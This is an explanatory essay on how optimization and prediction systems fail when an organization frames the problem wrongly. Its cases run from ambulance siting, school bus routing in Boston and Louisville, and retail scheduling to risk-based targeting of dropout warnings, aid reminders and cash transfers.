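Until the late 1960s, New York kept its ambulances at hospitals. Green and Kolesar recount that the city asked for a simulation of one Brooklyn district to test whether a satellite garage in the middle of the busiest area would help. It would, but the study also led to a better way to frame the problem. Ambulances did not have to be based at buildings at all, because only the end of their journey had to be at a hospital. New York began parking them at the kerb, and still did so in 2004.

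Early models of ambulance siting in Los Angeles and elsewhere minimized the average response time. Another common approach is to maximize coverage, the share of calls an ambulance can reach within a fixed limit such as eight minutes. Coverage is easy to explain and to write into a contract, but it treats an arrival after 7.9 minutes as a complete success, the same as an arrival after four, and an arrival after 8.1 minutes as a complete failure.

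Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2008), in *Ambulance location for maximum survival*, replaced the time limit with a survival function, a curve that gives the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest for each response time. They added this curve to standard siting models and compared the results on data from the ambulance service in Edmonton, Canada. The models that maximized expected survivors produced more expected survivors than those that maximized coverage. Some advantage was guaranteed, because no other plan from the same set can score higher on the measure the chosen plan maximizes. Whether real patients would benefit depends on how accurate the curve is.

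The two objectives can be far apart. In an example with invented figures, a town expects 100 cardiac arrests and has two possible sites for its ambulance station.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | 7.9 minutes for all 100 | 4 minutes for 60, 9 minutes for 40 |
| Chance of survival | 0.10 | 0.20 for the 60, 0.08 for the 40 |
| Coverage at eight minutes | 100% | 60% |
| Average response time | 7.9 minutes | 6 minutes |
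| Expected survivors | 10 | 12 + 3.2 = 15.2 |

Software that maximizes coverage picks Site A, and the framing loss is 15.2 − 10 = 5.2 lives.

Choosing by average response time would have led to the right site here, but it can also lead to the wrong one, because a minute of delay reduces survival more early on than later. Suppose a third site reaches 40 patients in four minutes and 60 in twelve, and patients who wait twelve minutes have a 0.05 chance of survival. Its average is 8.8 minutes, worse than Site A's, yet 8 + 3 = 11 people survive, compared with 10 at Site A.

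Choosing a site by the number of survivors also has problems. Site B gives the 40 more distant patients a slightly lower chance of survival than Site A would, and if they all live in the same outlying villages, the villagers may reasonably object, much like the residents of Walker's quiet district. Cardiac arrests are also a small share of ambulance calls, and a plan built around them could be worse for people with strokes or serious injuries, whose chances depend on time differently.

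### Traffic signals that count cars

Traffic signal control also involves deciding whose time counts. Some newer controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different signal timings, usually in a simulated road network, and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. If the reward is a reduction in vehicle delay, a full bus counts the same as a car with one person in it, and people waiting to cross the road are not counted.

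Suppose a controller must hold one of two groups at a junction for 30 seconds. The main road has 12 cars carrying 15 people. The side street has a bus carrying 10 people, and 8 pedestrians are waiting to cross at the same time as the bus. The figures are invented, and delay is in seconds, summed over the people or vehicles counted.

| What the objective counts | Delay from holding the main road | Delay from holding the bus and pedestrians | Who goes first |
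|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 360 | 30 | Main road |
| People in vehicles | 450 | 300 | Main road |
| Everyone | 450 | 540 | Bus and pedestrians |

Counting passengers instead of vehicles does not change the decision in this case. Only the third objective includes pedestrians. Like the library van's planners, who counted loans, cities may be tempted to use the data that are easier to get and leave pedestrians out. Sensors in the road can count cars, but a push-button at a crossing records only that somebody is waiting, not how many people are.

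The last objective is still incomplete because it counts 30 seconds in a warm car the same as 30 seconds in the rain, and it leaves out safety. A pedestrian who has waited too long may cross on red. If simulated pedestrians always obey the signals, a controller could keep them waiting without any penalty for that danger.

This is one reason to keep simulated results separate from results on the street. The average-speed experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, for example, used a traffic simulation in which software controlled some of the cars, not the signals. A simulation can show which of two objectives gives pedestrians shorter waits under its assumptions about how many people arrive and how they behave. Finding out whether a city's pedestrians are better off requires counting them at real crossings before and after the change, and at similar crossings where the signals stayed the same.

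## Which framing errors have been documented in school transport, deliveries and shift scheduling?

Optimization software is well suited to planning school buses, deliveries and shop shifts because there are many possible plans and an obvious cost to reduce. The errors documented here mostly concern burdens on people such as parents, drivers and shop assistants that do not appear in the organization's accounts. The fullest records come from two American school districts, Boston and Louisville.

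### Boston's bus routes

Boston's school staff used to plan bus routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools. The work took a team of ten about 3,000 hours, according to The 74, an education news site. In the winter of 2016 the district held a competition for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won.

In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe their algorithm, which assigns pupils to as few stops as possible within limits on walking distance, then links each school's stops into bus trips. It prepares several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, and picks the combination across schools that lets the district reuse the most buses. The plan that looks best for one school may be poor for the district if its long trips leave the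 buses no time to serve another school.

The algorithm's routes could serve Boston with 530 buses instead of 650. To make the change easier, the district removed only 50 in the first year, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports a 7 per cent cut in the fleet.

Minimizing the number of buses was fairly safe here because the constraints protected pupils from long walks, long rides and overfull buses. Pupils of any age had been expected to walk up to half a mile to a stop. The district shortened that limit for younger pupils after the algorithm showed that doing so would cost little, and most pupils now walk no more than a fifth of a mile, as K-12 Dive reported.

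### Boston's start times

One bus can serve three schools in a morning if they start at different times. Since 1990, Boston's schools had started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. The city planned to rotate schools through these times every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers because changes in their body clocks make it hard to fall asleep early. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

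The MIT team treated the choice of times as a second optimization problem. In simplified form, the software picks a start time t for every school S to minimize

Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

The first sum covers single schools, and c(S, t) is the penalty for starting school S at time t. A high school that starts before 8:00 gets a high penalty. The second sum covers pairs of schools and penalizes bad combinations, such as times that prevent two schools from sharing buses. One of the city's constraints was that large neighbouring high schools could not finish at the same time, because the crowds might make nearby public transport stops unsafe.

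After consulting residents, the district settled on four aims: to have more high school students start after 8:00 a.m., to have fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00 p.m., to give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and to save money on transport that could be spent in classrooms. It also wanted to pursue these aims equitably. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy of optimizing start times by these criteria.

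Under the proposed timetable, the share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. The plan would have saved another $12 million a year. But it would have changed the start times of 85 per cent of schools, with a median change of one hour. After protests from families, the district delayed the plan and then abandoned it.

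### What a changed start time costs a family

None of the four aims included the disruption caused by changing a school's hours. Parents may have to pay for childcare, change their own working hours, or get two children to schools whose times no longer fit together.

The formula could have included these burdens on families. The penalty c(S, t) could have grown with the distance between t and the school's existing start time, and the pair penalty could have covered schools with many siblings in common. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the model can include the families' concerns as further objectives.

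A large enough penalty would have kept every school at its existing start time, but the effect of a realistic one is harder to estimate. The first year's savings were about $100,000 per bus. If moving a school of 300 pupils by an hour saved two buses, the district would save $200,000 a year, or about $3.70 per pupil per school day over a 180-day year. If the move cost the average family more than that in childcare and lost work, the city as a whole would lose money, and only better sleep or some other benefit could justify the change. The district's transport accounts would still show a $200,000 gain, because they don't include families' costs.

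The team did study preferences, and found that families and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30 but disagreed widely, even within a single school. Each additional point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses. This is good evidence that Boston could not give everyone their favourite time. It is weaker evidence of how much a change in start times would disrupt families, because a parent who would ideally choose 8:15 may still have built a working life around 7:30. The team also found that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no extra transport cost. That suggests the city could have gained much of the health benefit with fewer changes if it had given up some of the $12 million.

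A serious argument against penalizing change is that it protects the existing timetable, which favoured richer neighbourhoods. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower survey response rates, so a penalty based on parents' answers might have given too little weight to the burden on their families.

Boston officials told K-12 Dive that parents needed more help to understand the trade-offs. Bertsimas said, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." That may be true of some parents, but others could understand the trade-offs and still have nobody to look after a child at 2 p.m.

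Some districts could instead minimize pupils' total travel time. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) notes the social drawbacks of changing start times and proposes this objective, since a shorter ride also lets pupils sleep a little longer.

### Louisville's bus count

Bertsimas and John Hanlon, a former chief operating officer of Boston's schools, later co-founded AlphaRoute, a routing company. In 2021 the school district covering Louisville, Kentucky, hired the company because of a shortage of bus drivers. When the new routes began on 9 August 2023, some children were not picked up that morning and others got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023). The district closed its schools for more than a week.

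The district then commissioned an independent audit. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* reproduces the form on which the district told AlphaRoute what it wanted. The district's main objective was to increase efficiency "in order to improve student experience", and its examples were later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note in reply began with "reduce bus count" and included a version of the later starts, but did not mention crowding or ride length.

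The district had hired AlphaRoute to reduce the number of drivers needed, so the goal of using fewer buses came from the district. But because the objective was the number of buses, pupils depended on the constraints for protection, and AlphaRoute loosened several of them, according to its notes.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
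| Extra time per pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Longest ride | Target used to be 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet pupils |
| Arrival before school starts | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before school ends | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |

Magnet pupils attend specialized schools that draw from a wide area. The district wrote the question marks itself, probably because whoever filled in the form did not know the answer. On a run with 15 stops and 45 pupils, boarding takes 22.5 minutes by the district's figures and about 11 by AlphaRoute's. The shorter boarding time makes it look possible to fit more runs into a morning.

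Allowing 11 minutes for boarding is a factual error if boarding takes longer. Having buses arrive only five minutes early is more clearly a framing error, because it leaves children who rely on school breakfast no time to eat it in the cafeteria. In Boston, the MIT team had required buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes early, although unloading might take only three, so that one late bus would be less likely to delay the next trip. AlphaRoute loosened some constraints but lowered the maximum number of older pupils on a bus, which made it harder to reduce the number of buses.

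The number of eligible pupils was also a poor proxy for the number who would ride. AlphaRoute planned seats for all of the roughly 62,700 eligible pupils, but drivers counted about 51,000 morning riders in December 2023. Some districts assign more pupils to a bus than it has seats because they know from past counts that many will not ride. Louisville kept few such counts, and one official said it relied on "gut feeling". AlphaRoute asked for ridership data in June 2023, after the district had fixed the start times.

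The plan also made drivers' work harder. They had previously made two runs each morning and afternoon, or three if they also served a preschool. Under the new plan, 324 of the 564 afternoon buses had four or five. Prismatic Services estimated that as many as 90 per cent of runs differed between morning and afternoon, so drivers could not simply drive their morning routes in reverse. AlphaRoute expected this to reduce the number of buses by 10 per cent. Total mileage rose by 45 per cent between December 2022 and December 2023, though other changes contributed.

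On the first day, 68 per cent of recorded morning arrivals came after the bell. The figure was 45 per cent at schools that started at 7:40 and 82 per cent at those that started at 9:40. The tracking data contain some errors, but delays carried over from early runs to later ones would produce this pattern. Marty Pollio, the superintendent, said the new schedule, unlike the old one, had no room for error.

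### A problem too big for routing

The district may have made its most serious framing error before the software ran, when it decided to introduce new start times, new routes and a new school choice plan all at once in August 2023. It had earlier planned to change only a few schools' start times, in 2022. The district ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 bus routes, and staff expected the choice plan to require at least 100 more. AlphaRoute's solution used 567 buses, about a third fewer than those figures imply. Boston had removed only 50 buses in its algorithm's first year, although the algorithm had found a way to remove 120.

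Louisville's staff also expected to have only about 550 drivers. The school board apparently never saw that estimate or the one for extra routes. The routing software could not recommend delaying the choice plan or paying drivers more, because neither was among its decision variables. The transport department, whose staff had more than a century of combined experience, might have proposed a delay, but the district's leaders excluded the department from most of the planning.

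Late changes then used up the time for corrections. The district normally finished its routes by early July, but according to the audit, AlphaRoute delivered the final version on 17 July. The number of stops then rose from 33,363 to 38,389. AlphaRoute and Pollio blamed district staff for adding stops without allowing the extra time to serve them. Prismatic Services replied that the original plan had left people out, and estimated that about 3,000 of the new stops were for 1,500 pupils the district had allowed to stay at their old schools.

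AlphaRoute rejects much of this. Hanlon told LPM News that the company delivered a complete plan in May, and that the district then requested another but did not supply the data for it until mid-June. He called the finding that the routes missed most of two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a stop. He also accused Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest because it advises school districts on routing. One of its clients is a Maryland district that the audit cites as a good example.

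The company repeated its case in a 16-page response, covered in LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024). Tatia Prieto, the lead auditor, answered that the May files were incomplete and that the district had received them only to check stop locations. She had earlier said that her firm sold neither algorithms nor routing software. The district's chief operations officer, Rob Fulk, also objected, calling Prieto's statement that the district was short only 17 drivers "patently false".

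These disagreements matter for deciding who was to blame for the first day, but less for judging the framing, because none of the objections LPM News reported concerns the halved boarding times or the five-minute arrival. Late delivery also does not explain why the problems continued. In January 2024, the auditors watched morning arrivals at 12 schools, and at ten of them at least one bus arrived after lessons had begun.

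### What delivery drivers know

Some of Louisville's new route sheets required bus drivers to turn round in the middle of a street. An experienced driver would have spotted the problem, but a map of distances does not show it. Amazon had a similar problem with its delivery vans, whose drivers often depart from the planned order of stops. They may know where they can park, which roads are awkward, or when a customer is likely to be at home.

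Software can already find a very short route through a van's stops. Amazon and MIT therefore designed the 2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge around a different task, predicting the order that experienced drivers would follow. Amazon had no complete list of what drivers knew, so it could not write that knowledge into an objective function, but it had records of their routes. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge: Data Set* (Merchán et al., 2022) describes 9,184 routes driven in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Entrants learned from some of these routes, and the organizers scored them on how closely they reproduced others, with zero for a perfect copy.

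The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, scored about 0.025. Their paper, *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), describes how they kept a conventional route optimizer and added constraints based on patterns in the drivers' records, such as drivers' tendency to finish one small delivery zone before starting the next. Minimizing travel time was therefore still useful once the constraints better reflected which routes were acceptable.

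The contest measured how closely predicted routes resembled drivers' routes, which is itself a proxy. It did not test whether the predicted routes led to faster deliveries or easier days for drivers. The recorded order of stops can also reflect how a warehouse sorted the parcels or loaded the van, so a model that copies it may preserve old constraints along with drivers' good judgement.

### Stable shifts at Gap

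Retailers often schedule staff by forecasting customer numbers and assigning just enough hours to match. This lowers the wage bill without losing sales if sales depend only on how many people are on the shop floor. It works less well if unpredictable shifts tire experienced staff or drive them away, because the schedule itself can then reduce sales.

Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, a randomized experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores in San Francisco and Chicago. All the stores gave two weeks' notice of schedules and stopped using on-call shifts. The 19 treatment stores also made further changes, including more consistent shifts from week to week, more secure hours for some part-time staff, an app for swapping shifts, and extra staff at selected times. The other nine stores were the comparison group.

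Sales in the treatment stores rose by 3.3 per cent relative to the comparison stores, while hours worked fell by 1.8 per cent. A store that had sold $10,000 of goods with 100 hours of work would sell $10,330 with 98.2 hours. Sales per hour would rise from $100 to about $105, in line with the study's reported 5.1 per cent gain in productivity.

Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than anything from Boston or Louisville. It suggests that a scheduler designed only to match hours to forecast demand can miss plans that are better for both the company and its staff. A more accurate forecast would not fix that, because the scheduler would still not account for how people respond to their schedules.

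The experiment covered a small number of stores at one retailer. It tested the changes as a package, so its results cannot separate the benefit of stable hours from that of extra staff at busy times. It also did not compare stable schedules with schedules made by a modern AI system. Forecasts remain useful for deciding how many people a store needs on a Saturday, but the results are evidence against letting the forecast alone decide who works and when.

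## Is predicting who is at risk the same problem as deciding whom to help?

Schools, job centres and welfare agencies use forecasts to choose who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone. They usually want to put help where it will do the most good, but their software ranks people by risk. A risk ranking shows who will probably do badly without help, and those may not be the people help would benefit most.

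Agencies can easily substitute predicting who is at risk for deciding whom to help, because they already have years of records on what happened to people, and a model can learn from them. Those records don't show how much help changed any one person's outcome, because each person either got the help or didn't. Estimating that effect usually takes an experiment.

### Four people and two places

Suppose a job centre has two places on a six-week course in writing job applications, and four people want a place. The figures are invented, and the example assumes the forecasts are exactly right.

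| Person | Chance of being out of work in a year, without the course | With the course | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Ben | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| Chloe | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| Dev | 40% | 20% | 20 |

If the centre selects people by risk, it picks Ana and Ben, and the expected number of people out of work falls by 0.05. Picking Chloe and Dev would reduce it by 0.45. The framing loss is therefore 0.40, or an average of two jobs for every five times the centre runs the course. Perhaps Ana is seriously ill and Ben looks after a parent, so better applications would help them little.

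Ranking people by risk is sometimes the right way to decide whom to help, depending on how the help works. The table illustrates this with three hypothetical kinds of help. The odds in the last row are the chance of avoiding harm divided by the chance of suffering it.

| What the help does | Gain at 10% risk | Gain at 50% risk | Gain at 90% risk | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every risk by 5 percentage points | 5 | 5 | 5 | Everyone gains equally |
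| Removes a fifth of each person's risk | 2 | 10 | 18 | People at highest risk |
| Multiplies the odds of avoiding harm by 1.5 | 3.1 | 10 | 4.3 | People in the middle |

A drug that prevents a fifth of heart attacks at every level of risk should therefore go to the patients at highest risk. But the risk scores are the same in all three rows, so an agency that has only the scores can't know which row applies to it.

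### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that schools saw a list of their students with green, yellow or red beside each name. About 11 per cent of students were marked red, meaning high risk, and the department recommended that schools attend to them first.

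*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade. The system sorted them well. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk students.

It did have a fault as a predictor. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, White students scored about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

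To find out whether the warnings helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly identical, but the software gave them different labels. Among 1,888 such students, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points. An effect that size would be valuable, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

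The system's accuracy doesn't show whether its warnings help students. If a warning leads a school to help a student and the student graduates, the warning looks like a mistake in the records. A department that judged the system only by accuracy would therefore rate it lower each time a warning helped a student graduate.

It is also hard to say why the effect was so uncertain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which dates the system's operation to 2012–2023, reports that the department gave schools no set guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what they did. Nobody can therefore tell whether schools did too little or did things that don't work.

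Randomized trials of similar systems elsewhere have not been very encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grades.

### What the school alone predicts

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data, including each student's test scores, attendance and race, and a second only on facts about the school and district, such as school size, budget and local income. They used about 160,000 students to train both models and another 40,000 to test them.

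Of the 11 per cent of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent for the school-and-district model. The full model was better at identifying future dropouts, but that matters only if the students it identifies gain more from help. Suppose help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Each list contains about 4,400 of the 40,000 students, so helping everyone on either list produces about 220 more graduates.

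This argument assumes that the gain from treatment is about the same at 61 per cent as at 68, which the study could not test properly. If it isn't, the gain could be larger at either level. The students picked by school had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues think they might respond better to help because they were closer to graduating.

Choosing by school passes over struggling students in good districts. About 10 per cent of the test students had less than a 90 per cent predicted chance of graduating but no priority under the school-based rule. However, choosing by school widens the options beyond tutoring or counselling for individual students to include smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10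 per cent of its dropouts.

The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to somewhere like New York City without further work.

### Why these people, and why so many?

Public health researchers had already used Kimball's name for this kind of mistake. In a 1999 article, *The Right Answer for the Wrong Question*, Sharon Schwartz and Kenneth Carpenter described a type III error in which researchers study why some people in a population have a problem and others don't, when the question is why the problem is more common in one place or period than in another. The causes of these two differences can be quite different. One of the article's examples was homelessness.

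In a town with 100 households and 95 homes, a model might use debt, illness and past evictions to predict very accurately which five households will have nowhere to live. If the council then helps those five compete for homes, five other households will miss out. Differences between households explain which ones are homeless, but there are five of them because the town is five homes short. The council has treated homelessness as a problem with particular households and left the supply of housing out of its framing.

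Perdomo and colleagues conclude that it is not hard to identify the Wisconsin students who need help, and that the main obstacle is finding interventions that reliably change students' lives. Their results are suggestive, because a student's school and district predicted so much about who would drop out. But a school's characteristics, like a student's, can predict dropout well without causing it. In the five schools with the most dropouts, over 90 per cent of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. The study can't show how much a bigger budget for those schools would achieve if their students' families stayed as poor.

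### Who responds to a reminder?

A direct test of ranking by risk requires an experiment that assigns help at random. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses one from the City University of New York. American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the priority deadline. In 2017 and 2018, the university and ideas42, a behavioural design organization, sent randomly chosen community college students extra texts and emails reminding them to renew. The experiment covered more than 53,000 students.

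The reminders worked well on average. In 2017, half of 25,167 students received them, and 43 per cent of those students filed by the deadline, compared with 37 per cent of the rest. In 2018 the gain was about 12 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half the students. Because reminders had gone out at random, they could compare reminded and unreminded students within any group a rule would have picked. They tested each rule only on students whose data had not been used to build it.

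| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest estimated treatment effects | About 68% |
| Those with the largest effects according to a simple model based on each student's chance of filing | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than choosing students at random. This is probably because a text message can prompt a student who intends to file and keeps putting it off, but does little for one who has left college. Students who had already dropped out when the messages were sent did respond less.

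The most successful rule in the table assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. Under that assumption, the gain is largest for students who are neither very likely nor very unlikely to file, as in the last row of the earlier table of hypothetical help. This rule beat the more flexible method, which tried to learn the treatment effect for each kind of student directly, because even data on 25,000 students gave only noisy estimates of who responds. A forecast of risk was therefore useful once the experiment had shown how the benefit varied with risk.

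This doesn't mean that agencies should always favour people in the middle. The ordering came from one cheap form of help, and an hour with an adviser might do most for the students whom texts don't help. Reminders are also cheap enough for the university to send to everyone. And the experiment measured whether students filed by a non-binding deadline, which is a proxy for staying in college. The experiment is stronger evidence that guessing whom to help can go badly wrong, because helping the least likely filers first would have sounded reasonable beforehand.

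Athey and colleagues cite a similar result from business. A 2018 study by Ascarza found that offering incentives to the customers most likely to leave a company worked considerably worse than targeting the customers an incentive was most likely to influence.

### Cash for the poorest, or for those who gain most

The case for helping the worst off is much stronger in poverty programmes than it is for reminders. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examines a cash programme in Siaya County, a rural part of western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000, roughly three-quarters of an average household's annual spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The study covered 653 villages, and its main analysis used 4,749 eligible households.

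The researchers used 16 facts of the kind poverty tests rely on, such as household size and major assets, to predict how each household would fare without the money and how much difference the money would make. They then compared the half of households they expected to be most deprived with the half they expected to gain most. Some households were in both halves.

| | Most deprived half | Half with the largest gains |
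|---|---|---|
| Spending per person without the transfer, compared with the average | 31% lower | 25% higher |
| Assets per person without the transfer, compared with the average | 75% lower | 58% higher |
| Income per person without the transfer, compared with the average | 43% lower | 9% higher |

The transfer raised household spending by 64 per cent more in the half of households with the largest gains than in the most deprived half. Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger households were better off before the transfer and gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Households headed by young or old people were more often among the most deprived.

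The conflict was weaker for food, but how much weaker depended on the measure. On an index based on questions such as how often family members had skipped meals, the most deprived half gained as much as the other half. On total food consumption, the half with the largest gains gained about twice as much. Every household got the same sum, so large families had less per person, and an index that reflects each person's meals will tend to show a smaller gain for them.

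Predictions of treatment effects can also be badly wrong. When Haushofer and colleagues repeated the exercise with ordinary regression, the predicted gains for the selected households were more than twice their actual gains. This is the winner's curse again, and it is why the researchers checked each selected group's gains against real outcomes.

### Putting the worst off first on purpose

Ranking by need is a framing error only if the agency aims to maximize total benefit. Many people think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. An agency that holds this view can knowingly accept a smaller total benefit.

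It can also put the view into its objective function. Suppose the value of a household's income is its natural logarithm, so that each extra dollar counts for less as income rises. Raising one household from $100 to $130 is then worth ln(130/100) = 0.26, and raising another from $200 to $250 is worth ln(250/200) = 0.22. The poorer household gets priority, although it gains $20 less. If the richer household would instead reach $270, its gain is worth 0.30, and it gets priority. The ranking depends on both need and benefit, and the choice of function determines how much larger a richer household's gain must be to outweigh a poorer one's.

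Haushofer and colleagues applied such curves to the Kenyan data. Under the most egalitarian curve they considered, an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth the same as a certain $33. Even then, 64 per cent of the households that an ideal planner would choose, judging by spending, fell outside the most deprived half. The figure was 49 per cent judging by assets and 41 per cent judging by income. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), the published version, concludes that choosing purely by deprivation is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

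This conclusion calls for caution. Households headed by widows, and those with few adults of working age, seemed to gain less from the money. If discrimination or a lack of opportunities explains that, giving to those who gain most would favour people who already had advantages. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that poorer households might need larger or longer support, or another kind of help. An agency frames the problem too narrowly if it takes a low treatment effect from one form of help to mean that the person would gain little from any. In the job centre example, the right way to help Ben may be to find someone to look after his parent.

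Some agencies will want to help the worst off even when the gain is tiny, out of respect or because abandoning anyone would be wrong. This aim is also defensible, but an agency that adopts it should say so and not advertise its ranking as the most efficient use of money.

Once an agency has decided who has priority, it must still decide how strictly to apply that priority. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two rules. Under a strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the budget, so none is shut out.

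Shelter figures from a large North American city in 2024 illustrate the difference, if families are assumed to have priority over single adults for permanent housing. Refugees were more likely to be in the family category. With homes for 5 per cent of the shelter population, a strict ranking would house about 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of other people. Refugees would be 26 per cent more likely to get a home, even though refugee status is not part of the rule. Giving 70 per cent of the homes to families and 30 per cent to single adults would cut that advantage to 13 per cent.

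Moon and Guha point out that an official may consider a gap of about one percentage point small, while a person waiting for a home sees other people with much better odds. They show mathematically that the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help can become very large when help is scarce and one group is nearly absent from the top categories. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help, the ratio is 40 to 1. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20 to 1, though the gap is still 39 points.

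The shelter example is much milder than that. The ratio also doesn't show which rule is better, because the model leaves out how much anyone gains from a home. If families with children are harmed far more by living in a shelter, a strict ranking may be worth its side effects. The model does show that even a perfectly accurate ranking would have those side effects, because they come from the rule and the size of the budget.

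### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a general case against systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. One example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Their first objection, tested in Wisconsin, New York and Kenya, is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Their other objections are that the target variable often differs from what people care about, the training data may not match the people the system is used on, social outcomes are hard to predict, performance differs between groups in ways technical fixes can't resolve, people have little chance to contest a decision, and people may game the measure.

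Any one of these problems might be fixable in a particular system. But Wang and colleagues argue that the problems are so widespread, and so hard to fix with technology, that a predictive optimization system should count as illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids them. The journal version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), puts the thesis slightly differently, saying that these concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". *AI cannot predict the future*, an article about the paper, offers 27 questions that campaigners can ask developers and developers can ask themselves.

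Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems right where a wrong decision can take away someone's liberty or income, but less clearly so for a list used to offer students extra tutoring. The argument is also incomplete without a comparison to what the agency would do instead, since a caseworker choosing by instinct is also making predictions, which may never have been tested. Wisconsin's system is a partial exception to the claim about predictability, because it ranked students fairly well and its weakness was in turning those rankings into help for students.

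Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the best-known defence of prediction in their 2015 article *Prediction Policy Problems*. They contrasted deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first decision requires only a forecast, because an umbrella doesn't affect the weather and is known to be useful in rain. The second requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, which a forecast can't show.

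Their main practical example was hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, and the benefits come over years, so a patient who will die of something else within a few months gains little from it. A good forecast of death can identify some operations that aren't worth doing, but it can't show which of the patients who will live for years would gain most from surgery.

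Most of the programmes in this section are closer to the rain dance. Tutoring, reminders and job courses are meant to change the outcome that the software forecasts, so an agency has to know how much they change it, and for whom. Sometimes earlier research provides this knowledge. Large trials may have shown that a drug prevents about the same share of heart attacks in every group, in which case a hospital can safely choose the patients with the highest risk scores. A school with a new tutoring scheme has no such trials. If it has places for only half of the students on its list, it could allocate some of the places by lottery and compare the results of students who won and lost at different levels of risk.

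## How can a framing error be told apart from bad data, bad execution or political disagreement?

When a project goes wrong, critics often say the organization solved the wrong problem, while the people who ran it often blame the data, a contractor or the public. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different repairs. Cleaner data won't fix a bad objective, and people may still disagree about whose interests matter most after the objective is changed.

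### A test in three questions

Three questions help to separate the explanations:

1. Would perfect data and perfect execution have removed the harm?
2. Would a different objective, with the same data and method, have removed it?
3. Did the people responsible, once they saw the result, agree that it was not what they wanted?

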